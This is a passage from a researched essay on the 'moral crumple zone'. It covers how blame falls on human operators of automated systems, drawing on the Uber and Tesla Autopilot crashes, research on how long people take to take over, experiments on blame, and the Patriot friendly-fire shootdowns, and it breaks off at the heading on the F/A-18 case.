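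The regulator's closing analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covered many more crashes. In 109 frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in eight. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes where they could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA studied only crashes, so these figures leave out drivers who looked up in time and cannot be used to estimate how often Autopilot's users stop paying attention.

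NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with few limits on using the system. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed. In 55 further crashes, the driver seems to have turned off Autopilot's steering without realising that they now had to steer, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the crash followed within five seconds. Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023, conceding that its controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

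### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. As he bent down to find a phone he had dropped, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla.

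Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", a phrase quoted by Carscoops. On 1 August 2025, after about seven hours of deliberation, a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the remaining 67 per cent on McGee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). CBT News reports that Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages to be divided between them. The jury instructions defined gross negligence as recklessness amounting to conscious disregard for other people's safety, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The size of the award suggests that the jurors thought Tesla had known about the danger.

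Tesla's lawyers asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, saying that references to the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026).

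Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups argued that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. NHTSA's comparison somewhat weakens this argument because Tesla lagged behind its rivals on driver monitoring, though NHTSA made the comparison after McGee's crash. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

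### A paid monitor and a customer

Vasquez and McGee made much the same mistake. Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road, had trained her for at least three weeks and had forbidden her to use a phone. McGee had the duties of any motorist and was using a product whose name, in NHTSA's view, suggests that the driver is not in control. On these facts, Vasquez had the stricter duty. But Uber had more power over her than Tesla had over McGee. Uber could put a second person in the car, watch the video and dismiss her, while Tesla could influence its customers only through the car's design and what it told them about the car. Employing the monitor therefore increases both the monitor's responsibility and the company's.

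Whether the case was criminal or civil mattered at least as much. A criminal court judges only the defendants prosecutors charge, and it does not divide blame by percentage. Once Polk had cleared Uber, Vasquez could use the company's share of the blame only to argue for a lighter sentence. The Miami jury, in a civil case, could find the driver mostly at fault and still make Tesla pay damages. Companies can be convicted of crimes, though, as Airbus and Air France were in France. Drivers who are customers rather than employees can also be prosecuted. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people.

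Benavides is also unusual. Tesla typically wins or settles such suits, and this was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. One jury's percentages are weak evidence of how people in general divide blame, which experiments test better.

### Were the drivers at fault?

One can easily argue that neither driver was a moral crumple zone. Elish's definition requires that the operator had little control, and both drivers had a working brake pedal and a clear view. Vasquez needed only to watch the road, which was her job, and she had repeatedly looked away during most of an hour's work. McGee was reaching for a phone while his car approached a stop sign at 62 mph. Both would have been at fault in an ordinary car. The operators at Three Mile Island could not tell from their control panel that a valve was open, and contradictory signals confused the crew of Flight 447. Neither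 driver faced such problems. A jury that heard the case against Tesla at length still assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault.

The reply is that the job itself produces the inattention. The NTSB reviewed research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring and concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. They also get worse as the automation improves, because they have little reason to keep checking a system that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The investigators described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". On this view, a company that gives someone such a job should expect lapses and design for them. NHTSA applied the same principle to Tesla, writing that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if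 the misuse is foreseeable.

This reply makes a convincing case against the companies but a weaker defense of the drivers. Complacency explains why attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a television show, which the NTSB also called deliberate. Drivers can still be at fault for a lapse that was foreseeable. The number of Uber drivers caught using phones doesn't show how common phone use was, because the company rarely checked. The evidence supports the view that the companies were at fault in addition to the drivers, but in Tempe only the driver faced a criminal penalty. Vasquez therefore fits the part of Elish's definition about taking blame that belonged partly to others, but not the part about having little control.

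The safety driver's presence also seems to have made the car less safe. Uber accepted a delay before braking and switched off Volvo's emergency braking because it counted on a person to step in. If Volvo's simulations are roughly right, an ordinary XC90 would probably not have killed Herzberg, even if its driver had never looked up.

Google had run into the problem in 2012, when it let employees use a prototype on motorways on condition that they kept watching the road. They soon stopped, and one turned round to search the back seat at 65 mph. Google gave up on a product that would rely on passengers to take over and aimed instead for cars that could do all the driving, although trained staff continued to supervise its test vehicles. Uber continued to rely on drivers to supervise its cars. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited the speed to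 25 mph and installed a camera that alerts the driver, and notifies a supervisor, when the driver looks away for several seconds.

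## Measurements of how quickly people take over

In Tempe, Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond, but the crash does not show how much warning would have been enough. Researchers have tried to measure this, mostly in driving simulators. A volunteer sits in a mock-up of a self-driving car, often while reading or playing a game. When the car signals the volunteer to take over, or a hazard appears on the road, the researchers time the response.

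Most researchers stop timing when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to switch off the automation. This response time is usually shorter than the full takeover time, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know which way to turn it.

### Fast averages and slow drivers

Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) reviews 25 earlier studies and reports a new experiment. Response times in the reviewed studies averaged 2.96 seconds, according to a later meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. In the new experiment, 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph either read a newspaper or watched the system until the car asked them to take over. There was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless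 cars crucial to safety*. Those with a newspaper were slower and varied more. Eriksson and Stanton objected to designing handbacks around the mean or median driver. But the 25.7-second response doesn't show that anyone needed that long, because nobody had a reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average response time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally take longer when they have longer, so these averages partly measure how urgent the situation seemed. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. Several other conditions also changed the result:

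- Holding a device added about 1.3 seconds.
- Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over.
- A sound or vibration drew a response about 1.4 seconds sooner than a purely visual signal, though few studies compared them.
- Drivers with their eyes closed took about 1.2 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, again in only a few studies.

The effect of practice suggests that the averages are too optimistic, since most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly and a real emergency may be a driver's first. But people in a simulator know they cannot be hurt and may not rush, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

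A rule that gave drivers exactly the average response time would leave many of them too little time. Most response times cluster at the fast end, but some are much slower, so the mean is higher than the median. In the 14 studies that reported both, the mean was about 12 per cent higher. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, which is common for skewed data, that ratio implies that about 40 per cent of drivers take longer than the mean. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, one driver in 20 would need more than 5.3 seconds and one in 100 more than 7.4. These are rough estimates for average conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread grows with the mean, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably slow the slowest ones even more.

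The distribution of takeover times also has a longer tail than the published averages suggest, because experimenters could not record a time for people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues point out that outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, cause collisions. A handback requirement set at the mean would leave roughly two drivers in five responding too late, yet the manufacturer could truthfully say that the car had given them the required time. Elish makes the same argument about autopilot certification.

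### Touching the wheel and watching the road

Drivers may still not be paying full attention to the road after they take the wheel. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, tested people in real cars, on a test track and on public roads, with a second driver simulating the automation. For up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, her participants looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers do. Measuring only the time until they switched off the automation would not have shown this.

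Even so, all of her participants responded to the requests and handled the situation that followed. *Automation aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the test-track experiments in detail. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. Nine to 11 seconds before they reached mock roadworks marked with cones, the car asked them to take over. None crashed, and they began steering no later than they had when driving the whole way by hand, but they drove slightly faster through the cones.

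These conditions were favourable because the participants had practised, the speeds were modest, and the warning was loud and included a tug on the seat belt. Even so, one driver once failed to switch off the automation within the six seconds allowed, and the display showed a message that the car was moving to a safe stop, the kind of safe default that Uber's car lacked.

### Volvo's test track

Drivers can also look straight at a hazard and do nothing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that recruited 106 Volvo employees and had each supervise a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another vehicle for half an hour. The first 30 received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road, and the car braked for them when the test hazard appeared. More than a third of them looked away for over eight seconds at a stretch,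 and one was asleep when the hazard appeared.

The other 76 had to avoid the obstacle themselves. They received written instructions or classroom training on the system's limits, and 60 of them watched videos that included a case where the car failed to detect an obstacle. The car reminded them to watch the road whenever they looked away for too long. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Their own car neither braked nor warned them. Twenty-one of the 76, or 28 per cent, hit the object.

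The drivers who crashed had their eyes on the road. Having their hands on the wheel did not help either, since 9 of the 30 drivers who had to keep them there also crashed. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the videos second by second and found that about a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered and none braked. Every driver who avoided the object had started steering at least one second before reaching it.

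Most of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, or had realised too late that it would not. After the test, 46 drivers reported high trust in the car, including all 21 who crashed. The drivers rated their trust after they knew whether they had crashed, which weakens this evidence. But another event in the same study also suggests that time was not the main problem. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane and stayed there for 8 to 18 seconds unless the driver steered back. Six of the 16 drivers in that test did nothing.

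Conditions on the test track may have inflated the crash rate. The participants worked for the company that made the car, there was no other traffic, and researchers were sitting in the back. Two of the drivers who hit the rubbish bag said they had deliberately left the car to deal with it. Some thought hitting it would probably not be dangerous, and on a real road they might have swerved.

There was also no handback in this experiment, because the automation never signalled the drivers to take over. When Pipkorn compared it with a test in which a request to take over came before the same event, no one had crashed in the second test. The drivers' roles also differed, as they were supervising in the first test and waiting to be called in the second. Her comparison still suggests that drivers learn from a clear request, but not from watching the road, that the car will not deal with the hazard.

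More recent simulator studies also show supervising drivers reacting late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Drivers using them began to brake or steer for pedestrians significantly later than in manual driving, and came closer to hitting them. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a test of 32 drivers whose car reached the limit of its steering in a bend. All 32 ended up in the oncoming lane. The car also braked for no reason, and 25 drivers could not override it with the accelerator, although half of the 32 had received an explanation like those in car manuals. The researchers concluded that the law should reconsider what it expects of drivers in these situations.

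### Operators of weapons

Evidence about drivers applies only partly to people who supervise weapons. A driver knows how to steer and can see the road, while an air-defence operator may have to judge from a screen whether a dot is an enemy. That probably takes longer, although a trained operator on duty should be more alert than a motorist who is reading. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column carried by *The Straits Times*, warns that AI is compressing "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, from hours to minutes or even seconds. The column doesn't give a measurement of how long a military operator needs. Its examples of people trusting machines too much are civilian, including the Volvo experiment and drivers who followed their GPS into rivers.

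### The takeovers that succeed

The best evidence for keeping a person in charge comes from airline pilots, who deal with faults in ordinary service. Pilots rescued Qantas Flight 72 after one such fault. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330, the same type as Air France Flight 447, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. One of the three units that supply flight data to the computers began sending false readings, including for the angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain was soon flying by hand.

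About two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down hard. The stall protection that Flight 447 had lost was working here, but it was responding to a stall that did not exist. The captain pulled back on his stick. At first nothing seemed to happen, then the aircraft responded, having dropped 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it dived again, and he recovered again. The crew could not clear the fault, so they kept flying by hand and landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive. Investigators from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted more than 100 injured people, 12 of them seriously injured.

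The captain could not have prevented the first dive, which came without usable warning. He helped by overruling the computers and then flying the aircraft for most of an hour without the autopilot. The automation had also handed back control early, two minutes before the emergency. A pilotless aircraft would have had the same false readings and nobody to disregard them, although its designers might have written different software.

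Accident files contain few rescues like this, because when a crew handles a fault and no one is hurt, there is usually no accident to investigate. Flight 72 was investigated because people were hurt. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that this distorts decisions about automation. People who want to reduce or remove the pilot's role cite accident data that implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents. But the industry lacks comparable data on how crews keep ordinary flights safe, so it bases its decisions on a small and unrepresentative sample.

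An example with invented numbers shows how much the share of accidents caused by human error can mislead. Suppose airline crews face a million malfunctions and mishandle ten, causing ten accidents, while two other accidents have nothing to do with the crew. Human error then accounts for 10 of 12 accidents, or 83 per cent, although the crews handled 99.999 per cent of the malfunctions correctly. If automation replaced them and failed once in every 10,000 malfunctions, it would cause about 100 accidents instead of ten.

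The same reasoning can also exaggerate pilots' contribution, because many malfunctions would do no harm if the crew ignored them and shouldn't count as rescues. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by the American pilots' union, says that pilots "consistently save the day", but the union has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a simulator study by NASA and the FAA, is more cautious. Its summary calls a well-trained pilot central to safety but acknowledges that nobody can verify this, because there are hardly any data on how many accidents crews avert.

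Experiments partly avoid the selection problem because researchers also see the successes. In the Volvo study, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object. Accident files covering the same events would have included only the 21 crashes.

### How late is too late

A handback is useless to almost everyone if it leaves less than about one second, as Uber's alarm and the typical disengagement in NHTSA's first set of Autopilot crashes did. About three seconds can help someone who is already watching and expects to act, like most of the Volvo drivers. Someone doing something else needs about three seconds on average just to touch the controls, and many people take longer. The FAA's three seconds for autopilots don't include the time spent noticing the fault, so they are more generous than they look beside these figures.

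Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise put the minimum useful time higher. One judged anything under seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another thought ten seconds seemed adequate, depending on the driver and the circumstances. International rules for some self-driving cars also use ten seconds. The test-track drivers who had 9 to 11 seconds all got through the cones, but 17 people are far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand handbacks. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot establish a safe figure either.

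Handing control back to a distracted driver with less than about three seconds left mostly shifts responsibility to the driver without making anyone safer, and the car should keep braking or steering itself. A handback with three to ten seconds left helps some drivers but not others, so the car needs a safe default in case the driver doesn't take over. It needs one even with a longer warning, because a sleeping driver may not respond at all.

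These limits apply to people doing a familiar task with the hazard in plain view. The crew of Flight 447 had more than four minutes between the handback and the impact, and probably about a minute and a half in which they could still have saved the aircraft, but they never worked out what was wrong. An operator who must first decide which instrument to believe may need more time than any driver in these experiments, and an operator facing an incoming missile may have less time than those drivers had.

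## Experiments on who gets blamed

A driver who gets a warning in the last second can seldom act on it, but other people may overlook that when they decide who was at fault. Elish inferred from headlines and court cases that they often do. Researchers have since tested the idea with vignettes, short invented accounts of an accident. Participants read one and rate how much each party is to blame. Researchers can change one detail of a vignette and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with a real accident. The participants are more like newspaper readers than jurors or investigators, so the method is fairly well suited to testing Elish's claim, which concerns the public's first reaction, but its results are a poor guide to verdicts.

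### When the driver and the car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments in the United States about a car that kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a back-up to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a person or a machine. In one version, the main driver held a course towards the pedestrian and the back-up failed to swerve. In the other, the main driver was on a safe course and the back-up wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants rated how much they blamed the person and the machine, or the company that made it, from 0 to 100.

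In all five experiments, participants blamed the person more than the machine when both had failed, but the size of the gap varied widely.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra points of blame for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Dilemma in which the car kills either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
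| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | The same kind of mock news article | 2.6 |

The last experiment deserves the most weight because it had the largest and most representative sample. The gap in blame between the person and the machine was about a quarter of the gap among online workers who saw the same material. In 33 of 40 demographic groups, participants blamed the person more. But the gap was small, at 2.6 points out of 100, and the average ratings for both the person and the machine were between 65 and 70.

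The gap arose mostly because participants blamed the machine less when a person was there as back-up. An earlier draft, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average blame ratings from the second experiment. A machine that hit the pedestrian while driving alone scored 75.6, but one with a person as back-up scored 59.5, about 16 points lower. A person driving an ordinary car scored 75.7, and a person backing up a machine scored 70.2, which is 5.5 points lower. The machine's larger drop fits Elish's metaphor.

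In the stories Awad and colleagues used, the back-up driver could have swerved and saved the pedestrian, so their study does not show that people blame operators who could do little. They asked participants how competent the two drivers were, and differences in competence did not explain the gap in blame. They did not ask whether the person had time to act.

### Drivers who are slow to respond

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked about the driver's ability to act. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In every story, a car had driven itself well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed.

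Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was watching the road, had spent a few seconds looking for a podcast, had briefly wondered what to have for dinner, had been reading the news for a few minutes, or was daydreaming about a holiday. Participants first rated how aware the driver would be and whether the driver could take control, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

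Participants understood that distraction makes a driver less able to respond. The researchers' fitted equations imply average ability ratings of about 75 out of 100 for the attentive driver and about 41 for the distracted ones. Yet those ratings had no detectable effect on judgments of responsibility. Participants rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer, and they did not shift responsibility to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to act. They blamed distracted drivers somewhat more than the attentive one, and were no more lenient towards a driver whose mind had wandered than towards one who had chosen to look away.

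In written explanations of their ratings, most participants argued that the driver should have been supervising, had chosen to buy or use such a car, or should have known from the manual what it required. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react blamed the driver less. Beckers and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants what research says about the difficulty of supervising automation, and they don't know whether doing so would have changed the ratings. Of the 250 people they recruited, 137 had never driven a partly automated car.

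The researchers' assumption that blame should fall as ability falls is disputable. A drunk driver brakes late, but few people would excuse the crash, because the driver chose to drink. Participants may likewise have blamed the driver reading the news for the distraction that lowered the driver's ability. The researchers included a daydreaming driver to separate reduced ability from fault, but some participants may consider daydreaming at the wheel careless too.

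The attentive driver had done nothing careless, and the researchers found no sign that the gap between driver and manufacturer was smaller in that version. But participants thought this driver could probably have taken control, so they may have seen the failure as the driver's own. None of the five versions clearly describes a driver who did everything right and had no chance to act. A cleaner test would compare an attentive driver whose alarm sounds as late as Uber's did in Tempe with one whose alarm sounds ten seconds before impact.

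The gap in blame between driver and machine was also several times larger than in the experiments by Awad and colleagues. This may mean little, because the samples and questions differed. But the car signalled a handback in one set of stories and drove on without a signal in the other. If the signal explains part of the difference, a handback requirement would move blame to the operator whether or not it left time to act. Neither team tested the effect of the signal alone.

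These experiments support one part of Elish's claim better than the other. They show fairly consistently that when a person and a machine both fail, the person's presence reduces the blame on the machine and its maker, though perhaps only slightly among the general public. The evidence is weaker that people ignore how little an operator could do. Participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues did ignore it, but mostly when judging drivers who had stopped paying attention.

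### When blame moves away from the person

People readily blame a machine that causes an accident by itself. In the first experiment by Awad and colleagues, when a machine back-up wrongly steered into a pedestrian, the machine's blame score was about 84 and the human driver's was 19, according to the 2018 draft. A person who made the same error as back-up to a machine scored about 87. The press treated the Therac-25 accidents similarly.

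Blame also shifts when the person cannot intervene. In the second experiment, the occupant of a fully automated car scored 32.6 for blame after a missed swerve. Participants gave slightly more, 36.3, to an ordinary car or its maker when the human driver missed the swerve, so they seem to give some blame to any party a questionnaire names. Beckers and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people held the vehicle or its maker responsible if the car had no steering wheel, pedals or switch to override it.

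The shift seems to be gradual. According to a literature summary in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026), Zhai, Wang and Liu found in 2023 that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Li and colleagues found in 2016 that participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when an autonomous vehicle caused it than when a human driver did.

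Oddly, perceived control mattered in these studies, while the driver's ability made no difference in the one by Beckers and colleagues. This may be because people look at whether the driver had a wheel to turn and pay less attention to whether there was time to turn it. If so, a driver whose controls are useless in the seconds available will still get the blame when the company leaves those controls in place. This is only a guess from comparing different studies, but one experiment could test it by varying the controls and the time available separately.

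Not every result fits this pattern. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention work by Franklin and colleagues in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested. By contrast, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi found that people mostly blamed the crew when they asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. They told respondents to assume that the crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For normal driving, 21 named the crew, eight the automated system or its manufacturer, and five the crew's organisation. For emergency driving, 19 still named the crew.

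Most of those who named the crew in both situations gave it most of the responsibility, on average more than 80%. The respondents were judging people in their own profession, who might be treating a patient when the crash happened. Their answers may reflect a sense of professional duty, in which case emergency crews would be easy to blame because they accept the blame themselves. But the sample was only 34 people from one station. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also did not describe the crash or say whether the crew could have intervened, so respondents had to imagine both. One respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while the system was driving.

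### Where the machine's share goes

The car experiments allowed participants to blame the car, which a court cannot do. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign that blame when they can't assign it to a machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a company's data. Each participant divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. More than a third gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

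For example, three participants had each assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45, so the company's share fell.

How common such shifts were depends on the standard of comparison. If the company should take on all of its AI's share of the blame, a shift occurred in 71 of the 97 cases (73 per cent) where participants had blamed the AI, with some of that share going to the victim or the user instead. If the AI's share should be split in proportion to the fault already assigned, the figure drops to 27 per cent. The lower figure is safer to use because rescaling alone explains the other cases. These users were not supervising a machine that handed control back, so the result applies to operators only by analogy. It suggests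 that the blame people would like to put on a machine doesn't automatically pass to the company behind it.

### How responsible operators feel

People left with no real choice feel less responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, a sound signalled a handover. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to some participants and only four, two or one to others, greying out the rest. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

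Participants with only one action left felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ from each other. A second option was therefore enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options. According to the abstract, neither did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results show a difference between one option and six.

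Participants with one available action could only accept or reject it, and participants across all conditions rejected every option less than 2 per cent of the time. Those with one action also made better decisions than everyone else in the first nine rounds, because the AI always left the correct action available. In those rounds, they could change the outcome only by mistakenly refusing it. Faas and colleagues question whether a rule should require human oversight in such a system, where the overseer adds little and does not feel responsible.

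These experiments measured how participants felt about themselves, not how others judged them, and nothing real was at stake. Still, participants who had no choice excused themselves, while outside observers in the driving study by Beckers and colleagues did not excuse a driver they considered less able to act. An operator in a similar position could honestly feel that the machine made the decision and still find that the public disagrees.

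### Machines that kill on purpose

Research on military decisions bears on the question less directly. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot made the decision. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a summary of research on life-and-death decisions by machines, reports that many people are willing to judge such machines morally and expect them to follow the same norms as humans.

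The survey measured what people think a pilot or a machine ought to do, not whom they blame afterwards. It also compared a human with a machine as alternatives, whereas a moral crumple zone requires both in the same system, with the person approving or overruling the machine's choice.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, tested the philosopher John Danaher's argument that robots can create "retribution gaps", in which people want to see someone punished although nobody can justly be held responsible. They gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany the example from Sparrow's *Killer Robots*, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved.

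This conflicts with a simple version of Elish's claim, since here the machine's involvement reduced the blame on the humans. It is easier to reconcile with the car experiments, where participants also blamed a machine that caused the harm by itself. But an air-defence crew often has to approve a launch or has a few seconds to stop one. Its members are more like the driver who failed to take over than the humans in Sparrow's example, so the public may be less willing to excuse them.

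## Friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries and USS Gettysburg

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen on board. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and its two crew members ejected and survived. In all three cases the crews that fired mistook the aircraft for an enemy missile.

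A driver who is unsure what is ahead can usually brake, but an air-defence crew has no equally safe choice. If it holds fire, a real missile may hit the people it protects, and if it fires, it may kill a friendly crew. The operator's role is harder to judge here than in the car cases because a system that stops and waits for an answer can also get people killed.

### How a Patriot crew works with its computer

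Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, and it answers to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the crews work. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 shootdowns.

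The radar detects an object, and the computer tracks and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so one that flies towards a battery is probably aimed at it. The classification appears on the operators' screens. The crew then has to use information the computer lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, to decide whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow them to fire.

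Crews can also query the object electronically using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the radar sends a coded signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that the object is a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only with an operator's consent, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, so their veto extends briefly past launch.

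In both modes, the computer keeps tracking and classifying while the crew judges the result, so neither involves a handback in the strict sense. Unlike a driver, the crew does not have to regain control, but it still needs time to check whether a classification is right.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The people running Safeguard could accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war, but Patriot watches lower and much busier airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it works badly in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

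That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for a person to control each step, but he objects that the Army then came to rely on the automatic mode in general, even though it gave operators few ways to influence the computer's decisions other than stopping an engagement. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this, and he says the officials he spoke to ignored him.

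### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it descended, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. That is far longer than Vasquez had in Tempe, but she could have seen the hazard by looking up. The Patriot crew had only a symbol on a screen, and everything that might have contradicted it was missing:

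- The crew queried the aircraft by IFF and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed.
- Coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF signal as a backup, but the battery did not have the codes to read it.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the wider picture of the airspace that other units shared.

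The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is coming straight at it has a strong reason to fire quickly, and the Army had taught its crews to do so. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army report on how well the system suited its operators, quotes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

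The takeover time for this crew is unknown, as it is for the crew of Flight 447. If the crew had had a working data link and had learned to doubt the screen, a minute might have been enough to call a headquarters that knew where the Tornado was. With neither, a second minute would have helped mainly by giving the computer time to correct itself.

### The F/A-18

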